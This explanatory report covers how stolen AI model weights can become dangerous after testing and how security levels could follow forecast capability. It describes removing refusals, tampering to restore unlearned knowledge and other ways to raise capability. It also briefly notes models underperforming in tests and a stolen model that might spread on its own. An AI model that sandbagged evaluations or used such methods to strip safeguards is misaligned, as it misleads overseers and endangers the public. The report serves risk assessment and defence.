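# Stolen AI models that become dangerous later, and how security levels should follow forecast capability

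## What a safety evaluation says about a model that can be stolen

Developers of the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and use the results to decide how closely to guard them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing their rules for doing this. Under most of these rules, if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability (a capability threshold), the developer must add stronger safeguards, which can include stronger protection against theft. A model below the threshold gets lighter protection.

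A model's abilities can grow after its training ends, because people keep finding ways to get more out of it. Someone who stole a copy when it was considered harmless can use those methods too. A security decision based on today's test therefore has to account for methods that nobody has invented yet.

### Weights, tests and elicitation

A thief would take the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine what the model produces from a given input. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but its weights are computer files, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and alter it. Most leading developers keep the weights on computers they control and let customers send in requests, which makes the model "closed". Others post the weights for anyone to download, which makes it "open-weight". In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to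 manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared an open-weight model to a helper that you take home. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can run and alter the model just as if it were open-weight.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) introduced the company's AI Safety Levels (ASL), a scale of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic placed its Claude models of the time at ASL-2 and reserved ASL-3 for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of copying themselves without human help. To detect those early signs, the policy listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours, including writing a simple worm that spreads across a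 small test network and planting a hidden behaviour in another language model. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts, with about $1,000 of computing for each attempt. Passing half the tasks counts as a warning sign.

Every number in that design affects the result. A model that fails with $1,000 of computing might succeed with $10,000, or with better software around it. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, covers careful prompting, access to tools, more computing at run time and further training on chosen examples (fine-tuning). Anthropic asked for the best elicitation techniques it knew at the time. It also wanted a person to read the records of failed attempts, in case the model had failed only because of a clumsy test setup.

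Safeguards make it harder to test what a model can do. Some are in the weights, such as training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and others are outside them, such as filters on inputs and outputs. A model that refuses to help with a weapon may still be able to, so a careless tester can mistake a refusal for an inability. Anthropic wanted testers to rule out this mistake. It expected that a thief could cheaply fine-tune the refusals away, so it defined ASL-3 by the model's underlying knowledge and abilities, whether or not the model would cooperate.

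A finding of no dangerous capability applies only to one model, tested with one set of methods on one date. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. It cites a 2024 finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that on certain tasks requiring independent action, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. If that holds at all widely, you learn more from knowing how someone tested a model than from knowing which model they tested.

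*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on governing AI for cyberattacks, concludes that a developer's evaluation gives a lower bound on a model's capability. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could yet truly put an upper bound on what such models can do. There is also some experimental evidence of models performing below their real ability in tests, which would lower the measured result further.

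If the testers fine-tuned the model, spent freely and tried harder than any plausible attacker would, their failure to find a dangerous capability is decent evidence that an attacker would also have failed that month, but it doesn't show that an attacker would fail later. To catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, Anthropic committed to testing every three months, in addition to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better training methods). The three-month rule makes sense only if a model can become more capable without another long training run.

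### What the developer can still do, and to which copy

Under the 2023 policy, if one of those later tests comes back positive for a model that customers already use, Anthropic would stop offering the model to new customers, check existing uses for serious risks and, in an emergency, quickly add the minimum extra safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers. Anthropic can also monitor what users do. Its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse of several Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, and CBS News reported that the company banned accounts and used what it found to strengthen its safeguards. These measures work because the requests pass through systems that Anthropic oversees.

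A stolen copy runs on computers the developer doesn't control. The developer can retest its own copy and learn that the stolen one has become dangerous, but it can't patch, monitor or withdraw the stolen copy.

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights, so open-weight models give the best available evidence on what happens to weights outside the developer's control. They report that hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but determined people can still get copies that someone has saved or posted elsewhere. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and anyone who holds the weights can trivially switch off safety tools that run outside the model. Testing for the worst case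 in advance is also hard, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists how to rigorously estimate what a model might do after realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

Comparing a stolen model to an openly released one probably understates the risk of the stolen model. A developer that plans to publish weights can prepare for losing control of them. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, for instance, it fine-tuned versions of them adversarially and reported that they stayed below its high-capability thresholds. A developer that expects to keep its weights may rely more on filters and account monitoring, which no longer apply once the weights are stolen. Bengio and colleagues similarly judge that stolen closed weights would carry much the same risks as open ones, potentially without any of the mitigations. A developer also might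 not notice a theft, whereas an open release is public.

### Risks of use and risks of possession

Anthropic's 2023 policy distinguishes two kinds of risk that a single safety test tends to conflate. Deployment risks come from customers or the company's own staff using a model. Containment risks come from merely possessing one, because someone might steal it or it might escape during internal use. The policy addresses deployment risks with rules on release, and containment risks with rules on when the company may train a model and how it must store the weights.

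METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) relies on the same distinction. METR objected to concentrating safety tests just before public release, as if AI models were cars or children's toys. Unlike a toy in a warehouse, a powerful model in storage is dangerous because it is worth stealing. In a footnote that matters more here than the main text, METR added that training a model is much less reversible than using it. Taking a model offline ends the risk from malicious customers, and stopping internal use ends the risk from staff, but the risk of theft continues for as long as the weights exist and security is weak.

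Strictly speaking, a developer can end that risk only by deleting the weights. Anthropic's policy provides for a meeting about deletion if a model overshoots its safety level during training. But deletion helps only before a theft, since afterwards it just destroys the one copy the developer could still study.

### The scenario in five steps

Put together, these pieces give a sequence in which a correct test result leads to inadequate security:

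1. A developer tests a model with the best methods of the day, finds it below the danger threshold and protects the weights accordingly.
2. Someone steals a copy.
3. Researchers, most of them with no connection to the thief, find better ways to draw capability out of finished models, and the thief applies them.
4. The stolen copy crosses the threshold.
5. The developer has no means of recalling it.

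The scenario can happen even if the evaluators made no mistake and the elicitation gap was zero at step one. There is usually some elicitation gap, which is the difference between what the test got out of the model and what a determined user could have got out of it with methods that existed on the same day.

Old methods remain available when new ones arrive, so the most that anyone can get out of a fixed set of weights can rise but never fall. Step four still isn't inevitable, because the improvements might be too small or might never help with the dangerous task in question. The threshold can also move. Anthropic measured danger against the tools and defences available without advanced AI, and allowed that a model might later drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if, for example, defences against biological attack improved. The argument therefore depends on how large the gains are and how fast they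 come, which are empirical questions.

Anthropic had published this idea by September 2023, when it explained why ASL-3 models need strong security. It called the risk that someone would use a stolen model as a weapon "significant". It also saw a small risk that a stolen model could "survive and spread" on its own after later advances in post-training, because nobody could say how large those advances would be.

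That is narrower than the five-step scenario. It covers only a model acting by itself, while the scenario also includes people misusing one. More importantly, it covers only a model that has already failed the test, and under the policy such a model gets security meant to stop most non-state attackers and make theft expensive for states. Anthropic promised to protect ASL-2 models only against opportunistic attackers, and didn't think that merely possessing the models of 2023 posed a significant risk. But its reason for worrying about ASL-3 models applies just as well to a model slightly below the threshold. That model's future gains are equally hard to estimate, and its security is weaker. Anthropic comes close to acknowledging this in the policy, where it says that higher levels might need a larger safety buffer because elicitation keeps improving.

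People may also steal a model for reasons other than building a weapon. As models become more valuable, a criminal group might steal one to sell, or a rival developer might steal one to catch up. The copy can then spread through resale, leaks or further thefts to people the original thief never had in mind, and each advance in elicitation lets them all do more with it. A developer that counts only attackers who want a biological weapon today will underestimate how many people have a reason to break in.

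### Two other kinds of theft

Theft of a model that its developer already knows to be dangerous is a more familiar problem, and in one way a simpler one. The test result is enough to justify the expense of strong security without a forecast of later elicitation, so the remaining question is whether the developer has built that security in time. In the five-step scenario, the developer may have fully followed its own rules, because they covered only what the model could do when it was tested.

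Someone who steals only a password or API key (the code that lets a program send requests to a model) can use the model, perhaps for a long time and to cause harm, but it still runs on computers that the developer or its partners control. The filters stay on, and the developer can cut off access once it notices the theft.

Access can still cause a lasting leak, because a developer can't take back outputs that someone has already collected. Just Security recounts that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. A rival can train its own model to imitate such outputs, a technique known as distillation. But the resulting model would have its own weights and abilities, so OpenAI's test results would not apply to it.

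## How a stolen model can gain capability without being retrained from scratch

Someone who steals a model's weights can strip out its refusals, which exposes abilities the model already had, or give it abilities it lacked when it was stolen. If the developer tested the model with its refusals switched off, the results already cover what a thief would uncover by removing them, so only added abilities can make those results out of date.

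### Removing refusals

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much capability a model's refusals can hide. They tested ten open-weight models, five from Meta's Llama-3 family and five from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights). They scored each model with its safeguards intact and again after removing them.

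Each time, they measured accuracy and compliance. Accuracy was the model's score on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. These questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them, but they serve as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Compliance was the share of requests the model answered instead of refusing, in a new set of about 1,100 openly dangerous requests. Accuracy multiplied by compliance gives a rough score for "effective dangerous capabilities", and the safety gap is the difference in that score before and after stripping.

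Suppose a model answers 80% of the knowledge questions correctly. If it complies with 5% of dangerous requests, it scores 0.04 (0.80 × 0.05). If someone removes its safeguards and it then complies with 90%, it scores 0.72 (0.80 × 0.90), although it has learned nothing new.

On the biology questions, accuracy in the Llama family rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Compliance, however, rose from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95% once the safeguards were removed. Because larger models knew more, removing the safeguards raised their scores more, in both model families. The intact models rarely complied, so their scores stayed roughly flat as size increased. Someone who tested only those models could have concluded that a model with 405 billion parameters was hardly more dangerous than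 one with a billion.

The score is only a proxy, because a model that answers a harmless question correctly might still do badly at writing out a dangerous procedure. The product would then overstate the danger. The ten models also had ordinary safeguards, and the gap might be smaller for models built to resist tampering. However, Dombrowski and colleagues note that other researchers have found those defences brittle too.

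Removing refusals took relatively little computing, as Anthropic had expected in its 2023 policy. One approach lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, but another left it about the same. A thief can therefore make a stolen model comply without losing much of its ability.

### A common unit for added capability

Added capability is harder to measure, partly because improvements show up on different tests. Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such improvements into a single unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the number of times more training compute that would have produced the same improvement. They calculate it as follows:

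1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute *C* and record its score on some test.
2. Apply the enhancement to the model and record the new, higher score.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would have needed to reach the higher score.
4. Divide: compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*.

Toolformer, for example, is a language model with about 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. The original training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and the fine-tuning added about 10¹⁹, or roughly 0.1%. On tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model whose training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, about 20 times as many. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing the training compute more than 20-fold.

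On a different set of question-answering tests, the same method gives a gain of more than 7. On translation it gives about 1, which means no gain, even though one of Toolformer's tools was a translator. The gain from tools therefore depends on the task. The comparison is also noisy, because Toolformer and GPT-3 come from different model families and may differ for reasons unrelated to tools.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They took fourteen enhancements from published papers and estimated the gain from the results reported there, usually as a lower bound. Most of the gains were above 5 and many were above 20. These are some of them:

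| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times higher |
| An agent that searches through many attempts | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times higher |
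| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | About 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on harder maths tests | About 10% | Unchanged |

Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the compute for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cost about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Many more organisations can afford to improve a leading model than the few that can afford to train one.

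The estimates for individual enhancements are less reliable. Researchers tend to report the tests on which their method looks best, and a gain measured in training compute can look large simply because extra compute barely improves scores on that test. When Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the gain from step-by-step reasoning with data from more recent models, they got a smaller figure. Gains from several enhancements also can't simply be multiplied together. Three enhancements that are each equivalent to 10 times the training compute would multiply to 1,000 times, but Davidson and colleagues suspect that the true combined gain is much lower.

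Measuring improvements by the equivalent amount of extra training compute also fails in the cases that matter most for safety. If a model can't do a task at all on its own but an agent built on it can, no amount of extra training compute gives a sensible comparison. Davidson and colleagues left several agents out of their estimates for this reason.

### More computing at run time

*Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three main ways to improve a finished model. "Inference gain" comes from using more computing power at run time, "systems gain" from tools and the software around the model, and "asset gain" from restricted resources such as classified data. The paper counts narrow fine-tuning as a systems gain, but this section treats further training separately because having the weights gives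 a thief far more freedom to do it.

The method that takes the least ingenuity is to use more computing power when running the model, either by letting it work for longer or by having it try many times and keeping the best attempt. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave models different budgets of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on narrow cybersecurity tasks. Success rates rose steadily with the budget. Models solved around 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. Testing with only 1 million tokens would therefore have underestimated the models on both kinds of task.

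Even a test with a very large token budget may not reach the limit of a model's capability. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in simulated networks in April 2026, the model's performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, where the test stopped.

A small amount of compute can also improve a model. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used the equivalent of eight hours on one H100, a common AI chip, to raise an open-weight model's performance on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting score. They did this without help from a stronger model or outside information. The puzzles came from a competition for high school students, and extra attempts brought diminishing returns, so the result shows that the first improvements take little compute but is weak evidence about serious attacks.

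Anyone who can pay for the machines can make a stolen model more capable by using more computing each time it runs, and techniques for using that computing well are published. Goemans and colleagues describe a new technique that brought a downloadable model with only 4 billion parameters to the level of larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. The extra computing must be paid for with every use, but this expense matters much less to a thief with one target than to a company with millions of customers.

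How much a stolen copy gains from running longer depends partly on its age. According to AISI, many models used to plateau quickly because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. It says leading models have made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual in cybersecurity tests only since about November 2025. A thief who stole a model in 2023 and simply ran it for longer would probably have gained little.

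How much a stolen model can gain also depends on the task. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. On a medical test, every model stopped improving within the standard computing budget. By the same reasoning, a stolen model should gain more at breaking into computers than at biological work, where feedback has to come from a laboratory.

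### Tools and scaffolds

A scaffold is software that organises a model's work. It might split a job into steps, store notes, run other programs and send the results back to the model. For example, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gives a language model a code browser and a debugger. Goemans and colleagues describe it as the first system of its kind to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

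Better scaffolds can make an older model outperform a newer one. In one paper that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, GPT-3.5 in an elaborate scaffold scored higher on a coding test than its successor, GPT-4, did with basic prompting. The scaffold used about 80 times as much run-time computing, and GPT-4 would have improved with a scaffold too. But someone who had only GPT-3.5 could have used the scaffold to reach a score that had previously seemed to require a better model.

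Building a good scaffold takes expertise and some computing power for trial and error, though Goemans and colleagues point to groups with few resources that have done it. Copying one takes much less. Methods spread freely once they are known, so a thief can wait for academics, companies and hobbyists to develop them. Some attackers also build their own. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, even though Anthropic controlled the service.

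Most scaffolds, the software that people build around models, don't make models more capable in ways that matter for safety. Standard tools and prompts are widely available, and a competent tester will already have used them. Gains beyond what testing found come from the minority of scaffolds that do something new, and a developer can't easily predict which those will be.

### Restricted assets

Goemans and colleagues give examples of resources that the people who test a model cannot access, including undisclosed software vulnerabilities, data on enhanced pathogens, specialised hardware and government expertise in nuclear physics. A model that can do little with public information might do a good deal more with these resources.

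Few actors have such assets, and most of those are governments. A government may spend little to use them, since it already owns them. The method doesn't spread publicly, because its value comes from assets that are secret. This kind of gain is therefore less relevant to a criminal who buys a leaked copy than to a state that steals the original.

Nobody outside those governments can say how large the gains are. Goemans and colleagues argue that they could be significant, and cite Davidson and colleagues for the claim that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. The closest match in the 2023 survey is weak support for this. A fitted curve gave a 1,700-fold gain on one maths test from fine-tuning on scientific papers, but Davidson and colleagues thought some of the curve's estimates implausibly high, and the same fine-tuning gave only about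 a fivefold gain on easier tests. Fine-tuning on scientific papers is also little evidence of what a model could do with a secret weapons archive.

### Further training

A thief can also keep training the model. This changes the weights, so anyone who later receives a copy also gets the improvement. The thief might train it on specialist material or on data the model generates. In one experiment in the 2023 survey, models wrote programming puzzles, attempted them, and then trained on the solutions that ran correctly. This improved their scores on a coding test as much as increasing training compute more than 22-fold would have, and it used about 0.04% of the original training compute.

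Researchers publish many such methods, but applying them to a very large model requires suitable equipment. Dombrowski and colleagues could not fine-tune the 405-billion-parameter Llama model with their standard software on a machine with eight H100 chips, so they had to write separate code for a compressed version of the model. This would slow down an amateur but would hardly hinder a rival AI company.

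Fine-tuning on a newer model's outputs can also make a stolen model more capable. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that outputs from a stronger, safeguarded model could raise a weaker open-weight model's dangerous capability. In one chemistry setting, this closed about 40% of the gap between the weaker model and an unrestricted version of a leading one. The effect grew with the stronger model's capability.

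When a thief takes the best model in the world, there is no better model for it to learn from. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2023 that, for this reason, learning from a teacher can't improve the largest existing models. This protection is temporary. Within months, other developers release a better model, and the stolen one can then learn from it without the thief having to invent anything.

The evidence covers only chemistry. In slides for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Kaunismaa and colleagues left open whether the result would hold in fields that depend more on knowledge, such as biology. An automated judge also did most of the scoring, though it agreed with human experts in 88% of comparisons.

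### What later methods do for a fixed model

The ideal experiment would score the same model weights each year with the best methods then available, preferably on dangerous tasks. Few measurements come close. The 2023 survey can't substitute for this experiment, because many of the enhancements it covered have since become standard. A model stolen in 2026 already reasons step by step and uses tools, and its developer will have tested it doing both.

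Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* in August 2025. The study is one of the closer approximations of how much a stolen model could gain from further training. It measures the effect of reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. It compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, the older model on which o1 was probably built. On a test of PhD-level science questions, the improvement was equivalent to using about 9 times more training compute. A comparison of two Claude models gave a central estimate of about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning training probably used less than 20% as much compute as the training that came before it.

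If those figures are roughly right, someone who stole GPT-4o's weights in 2024 could in principle have achieved a tenfold gain using a method that became public later. But Epoch AI had to guess which models shared a base, and its figures combine the benefits of training and longer thinking at run time, which each contributed about half of the gain in the Claude comparison. About a tenth of the tests it examined showed essentially no improvement. Even 20% of the cost of a leading model can be tens of millions of dollars, more than most criminal groups can afford.

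The chemistry result is closer to the ideal in that it concerns a dangerous field and the weaker model started from the same weights while its teachers improved, but it covers only one kind of enhancement. AISI's experiments also hold the model fixed, but they vary the tester's spending rather than the date of the method.

Larger estimates of algorithmic progress don't apply directly to stolen weights. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. This figure comes from comparing successive new models, so it combines gains from methods a thief could apply to an old model with gains from better ways of training a model from the beginning, which don't help someone whose copy is already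 trained.

At least one forecast deals specifically with gains from post-training enhancements. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* grew out of work at SaferAI, an organisation concerned with AI risk. It comes with a warning that it contains a lot of "guess-work", which was probably unavoidable with so little data.

### Whether the original model sets a ceiling

Goemans and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument: enhancement may not change the risk much, because the original model may limit what any enhancement can achieve. Big Sleep and other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, so the quality of the model may still matter more than the software around it. Other evidence supports this objection. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools, step-by-step reasoning helped large models more than small ones, and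 in AISI's tests newer models gained more from extra computing than older ones.

Goemans and colleagues reply that the number of people who can do something dangerous matters, as well as the highest level of capability anyone can reach. If cheap enhancements can bring weaker models up to a given level of capability, more actors can reach that level, even if the most capable systems still depend on the best models.

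Even with this reply, much of the objection holds, but it is weaker for stolen models than for AI in general. A ceiling on a stolen model's capability makes the model safe only if the ceiling is below the danger threshold. A model that narrowly passed its safety test can become dangerous without catching up with the frontier, and may need only a small improvement. Thieves will also tend to take the best models they can get, and the evidence above suggests that these models benefit most from enhancement.

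The objection is stronger when a task depends on knowledge the model never acquired. Longer thinking won't supply a missing laboratory fact, though further training or a restricted dataset might. So how much a stolen model can improve probably varies by danger, and a developer can't infer the possible improvement in biology from results in coding.

In 2023 Davidson and colleagues proposed research into whether there is a limit to how much enhancements can improve a model in total, because knowing it would let policymakers predict how much more dangerous a model could become. In June 2026 Goemans and colleagues were still asking researchers to measure the difference between base models and their enhanced versions and to forecast how it will grow.

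## Estimating when a stolen model would cross a danger threshold

To estimate when a stolen model would become dangerous, a developer takes the model's measured capability, adds what the tests missed and the gains later methods will bring, and compares the total with the capability threshold. These inputs are hard to get, and evaluators have so far done better at finding what their tests miss than at forecasting later gains.

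### The crossing time

Effective compute can serve as a common scale. Suppose a model's test result corresponds to an effective compute of *C*, and the danger threshold to *T*. If the test missed something, the model's real capability that day was higher by some factor *E*, the elicitation gap, where *E* = 1 means the test missed nothing. The remaining buffer is the factor that still separates the model from the threshold:

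*B* = *T* / (*C* × *E*)

Suppose also that each year's new methods improve this fixed set of weights as much as *g* times more training compute would have. After *t* years the total gain is *g*ᵗ, so the model reaches the threshold when *g*ᵗ = *B*. Solving for *t* gives the crossing time in years:

*t* = ln *B* / ln *g*

The table works this out for a buffer of 6x, the size Anthropic aimed for in 2023. The last column assumes that the test missed a factor of 3, so the actual buffer was only 2x.

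| Gain per year (*g*, illustrative) | Crossing time with a true 6x buffer | Crossing time if the test missed 3x |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 months | 12 months |
| 4 | 15.5 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 9 months | 3.6 months |

These values of *g* are only illustrations, since nobody has a good measurement for a fixed model on a dangerous task. The unnoticed gap shortens the estimate by 19 months at the slowest rate and by just under 6 months at the fastest. A gap of 6x would leave no time, because the model would already have been at the threshold on the day it passed.

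A missed factor of 3 is plausible. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, quotes the company's admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting. The 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues estimated that this technique alone was often worth more than 3x. Anthropic had also written that it expected it had "substantially under-elicited" Claude 3. An Anthropic employee replied to the commentary that Claude 3 was so far below the thresholds that the risk of crossing them was low even with better elicitation. That may well be right, but the same mistake would matter a great deal for a model closer to the thresholds.

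According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the 2024 policy included an "informal estimate" that post-training gains had contributed about 3x a year to the progress of leading models. With *g* = 3, a 6x buffer lasts about 20 months, or about 8 months if the test underestimated the model by a factor of 3. The commentary suggests that 3x may be too high. The estimate also covers progress across successive models, and an old set of weights might gain less.

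The time to the threshold runs from the day of the test, because methods improve whether or not anyone has stolen the model. At *g* = 4, a model with a 6x buffer that is stolen a year after its test is only three and a half months from the threshold.

### Anthropic's budget, buffer and testing schedule

Anthropic (2023) set rules for several of these inputs. It classed a model as ASL-3 if the model could do something dangerous immediately or after further work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, testers had to consider what up to $1 million of further work could add. Most of the fine-tuning in the 2023 survey cost less than 1%, so the rule covered much of what a thief could have done at the time.

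The rule limits the elicitation gap but leaves out later gains, because Anthropic counted only techniques it already knew about. Once someone publishes a better technique, an attacker would get more capability from the same 1%. A state or a rival developer could also spend more than 1%, which reasoning training, for example, may require.

Anthropic also aimed to set its warning score so that a model would reach it while still 6x short of the danger threshold. It tested after every 4x increase in effective compute, so that a model in training couldn't cross the threshold between tests. But further training can use up most of this buffer. A model that scores just below the warning level and then trains for another 4x is only 1.5x short of the threshold when the next test is due. If it is stolen then, it would cross the threshold in 3.5 months at *g* = 4, compared with 15.5 months for the full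 6x. To cover both further training and later elicitation, a buffer must be at least the product of the two factors.

In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened its re-test interval from three months to six, counted in calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of better elicitation. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the company's explanation that the shorter schedule had pushed teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. That's a reasonable trade if the thorough tests shrink the elicitation gap. But six months of progress doubles what a thief can get out of the weights at *g* = 4, and roughly triples it at *g* = 10. In the table's worst case, the model crosses the threshold after 3.6 months, so a three-month schedule would include a test just before the crossing, while the first test on a six-month schedule would come after it.

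The commentary also describes a loophole. Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, so it could check at five and a half months, find nothing due, and not check again until seven and a half.

The same revision also required something closer to a forecast, because Anthropic now had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. In a footnote, the company said it left headroom in case someone stole the model "in the months following testing" and improved it, as in the five-step scenario. Anthropic didn't specify how much headroom or how many months, and conceded that estimating these future effects was very difficult.

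"Widely accessible" also narrows the promise, because Anthropic meant techniques available to a moderately resourced group without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. The standard would not cover a government that combined stolen weights with its own classified data, and it might not cover a rival AI company with its own training systems.

By July 2026 Anthropic had moved away from fixed levels. It said it could not yet specify in much detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold, and it recommended that developers make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold. A developer could include a crossing-time estimate in such an argument, with its own values for *B* and *g*, but a reviewer would have to judge those values without an agreed buffer to compare them with.

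### Re-testing after a theft

When customers use a model through the developer's servers, regular testing limits how long the model can be dangerous without the developer knowing. If the developer runs a good test every six months, the limit is about six months plus the time the test takes.

After a theft, the same test can only inform the developer, which might then warn a government or the most likely targets. A developer that never noticed the theft won't know to warn anyone.

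Re-testing is more useful while the developer still has the only copy of the model, because the developer may be able to respond to a bad result by strengthening security before a theft. But the test detects a crossing only after it has happened, so a developer that needs a long time to improve its security has to act on a forecast instead.

### Tests that imitate someone holding the weights

To find out what a thief could do with a model, testers have to remove its safeguards first, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025). A company may even keep a version without safeguards for its own research, and a thief might take that version.

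Bowen and colleagues reviewed what companies had published and found that few had tested their models both with and without safeguards. Google's published results for Gemini 1.5 covered only the safeguarded model. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude models but did not say how often that version still refused. Outside evaluators mostly tested models through the same interface customers use, so the public could learn little from their results about how dangerous a theft would be.

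Besides removing refusals, a thief can change the model's weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a tester misses by using prompts alone. The researchers, several of whom work with AISI, took a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and applied eight "unlearning" methods, which train a model to lose a particular kind of knowledge, in this case biology that someone could use for harm. Counting versions saved at different stages of training and one from earlier work, they had 65 models.

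They then tried to bring the knowledge back. Five attacks searched for prompts that would draw it out. Six tampered with the model itself, by altering either its weights or the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs. These are the scores on multiple-choice biology questions for the original model and three of the methods:

| Model | Before attack | Best prompting attack | Best tampering attack |
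|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing removed | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting looked like the best method overall, because it appeared to remove the biology knowledge and left other abilities mostly intact. When tested only with prompts, that model scored 28%, little better than guessing, so a tester could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering recovered nearly all of it. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. The method designed to resist tampering did so, but the resulting model struggled to write fluently, so few people would want to use it.

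The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompting attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI also supplied a prompting attack that it had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Che and colleagues compare testing with fine-tuning to designing a building for several times its expected load, because it gives a more cautious estimate of what prompting might later reveal.

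In the top row of the table, where nothing was removed, tampering raised the score by one point. These attacks recovered knowledge the model already had and added almost none, so they help measure the elicitation gap but show very little about later gains. The experiments also used only one small model, and Che and colleagues warn that others may behave differently. *TamperBench* (2026) should make more comparisons possible. This toolkit lets different teams run the same tampering attacks and score both a model's compliance with harmful requests and its remaining general ability.

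Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI went further and tried to add dangerous capabilities to it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had technical skill, good data and a seven-figure computing budget. They took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for successful answers. They first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Then they trained separate versions for biology and hacking.

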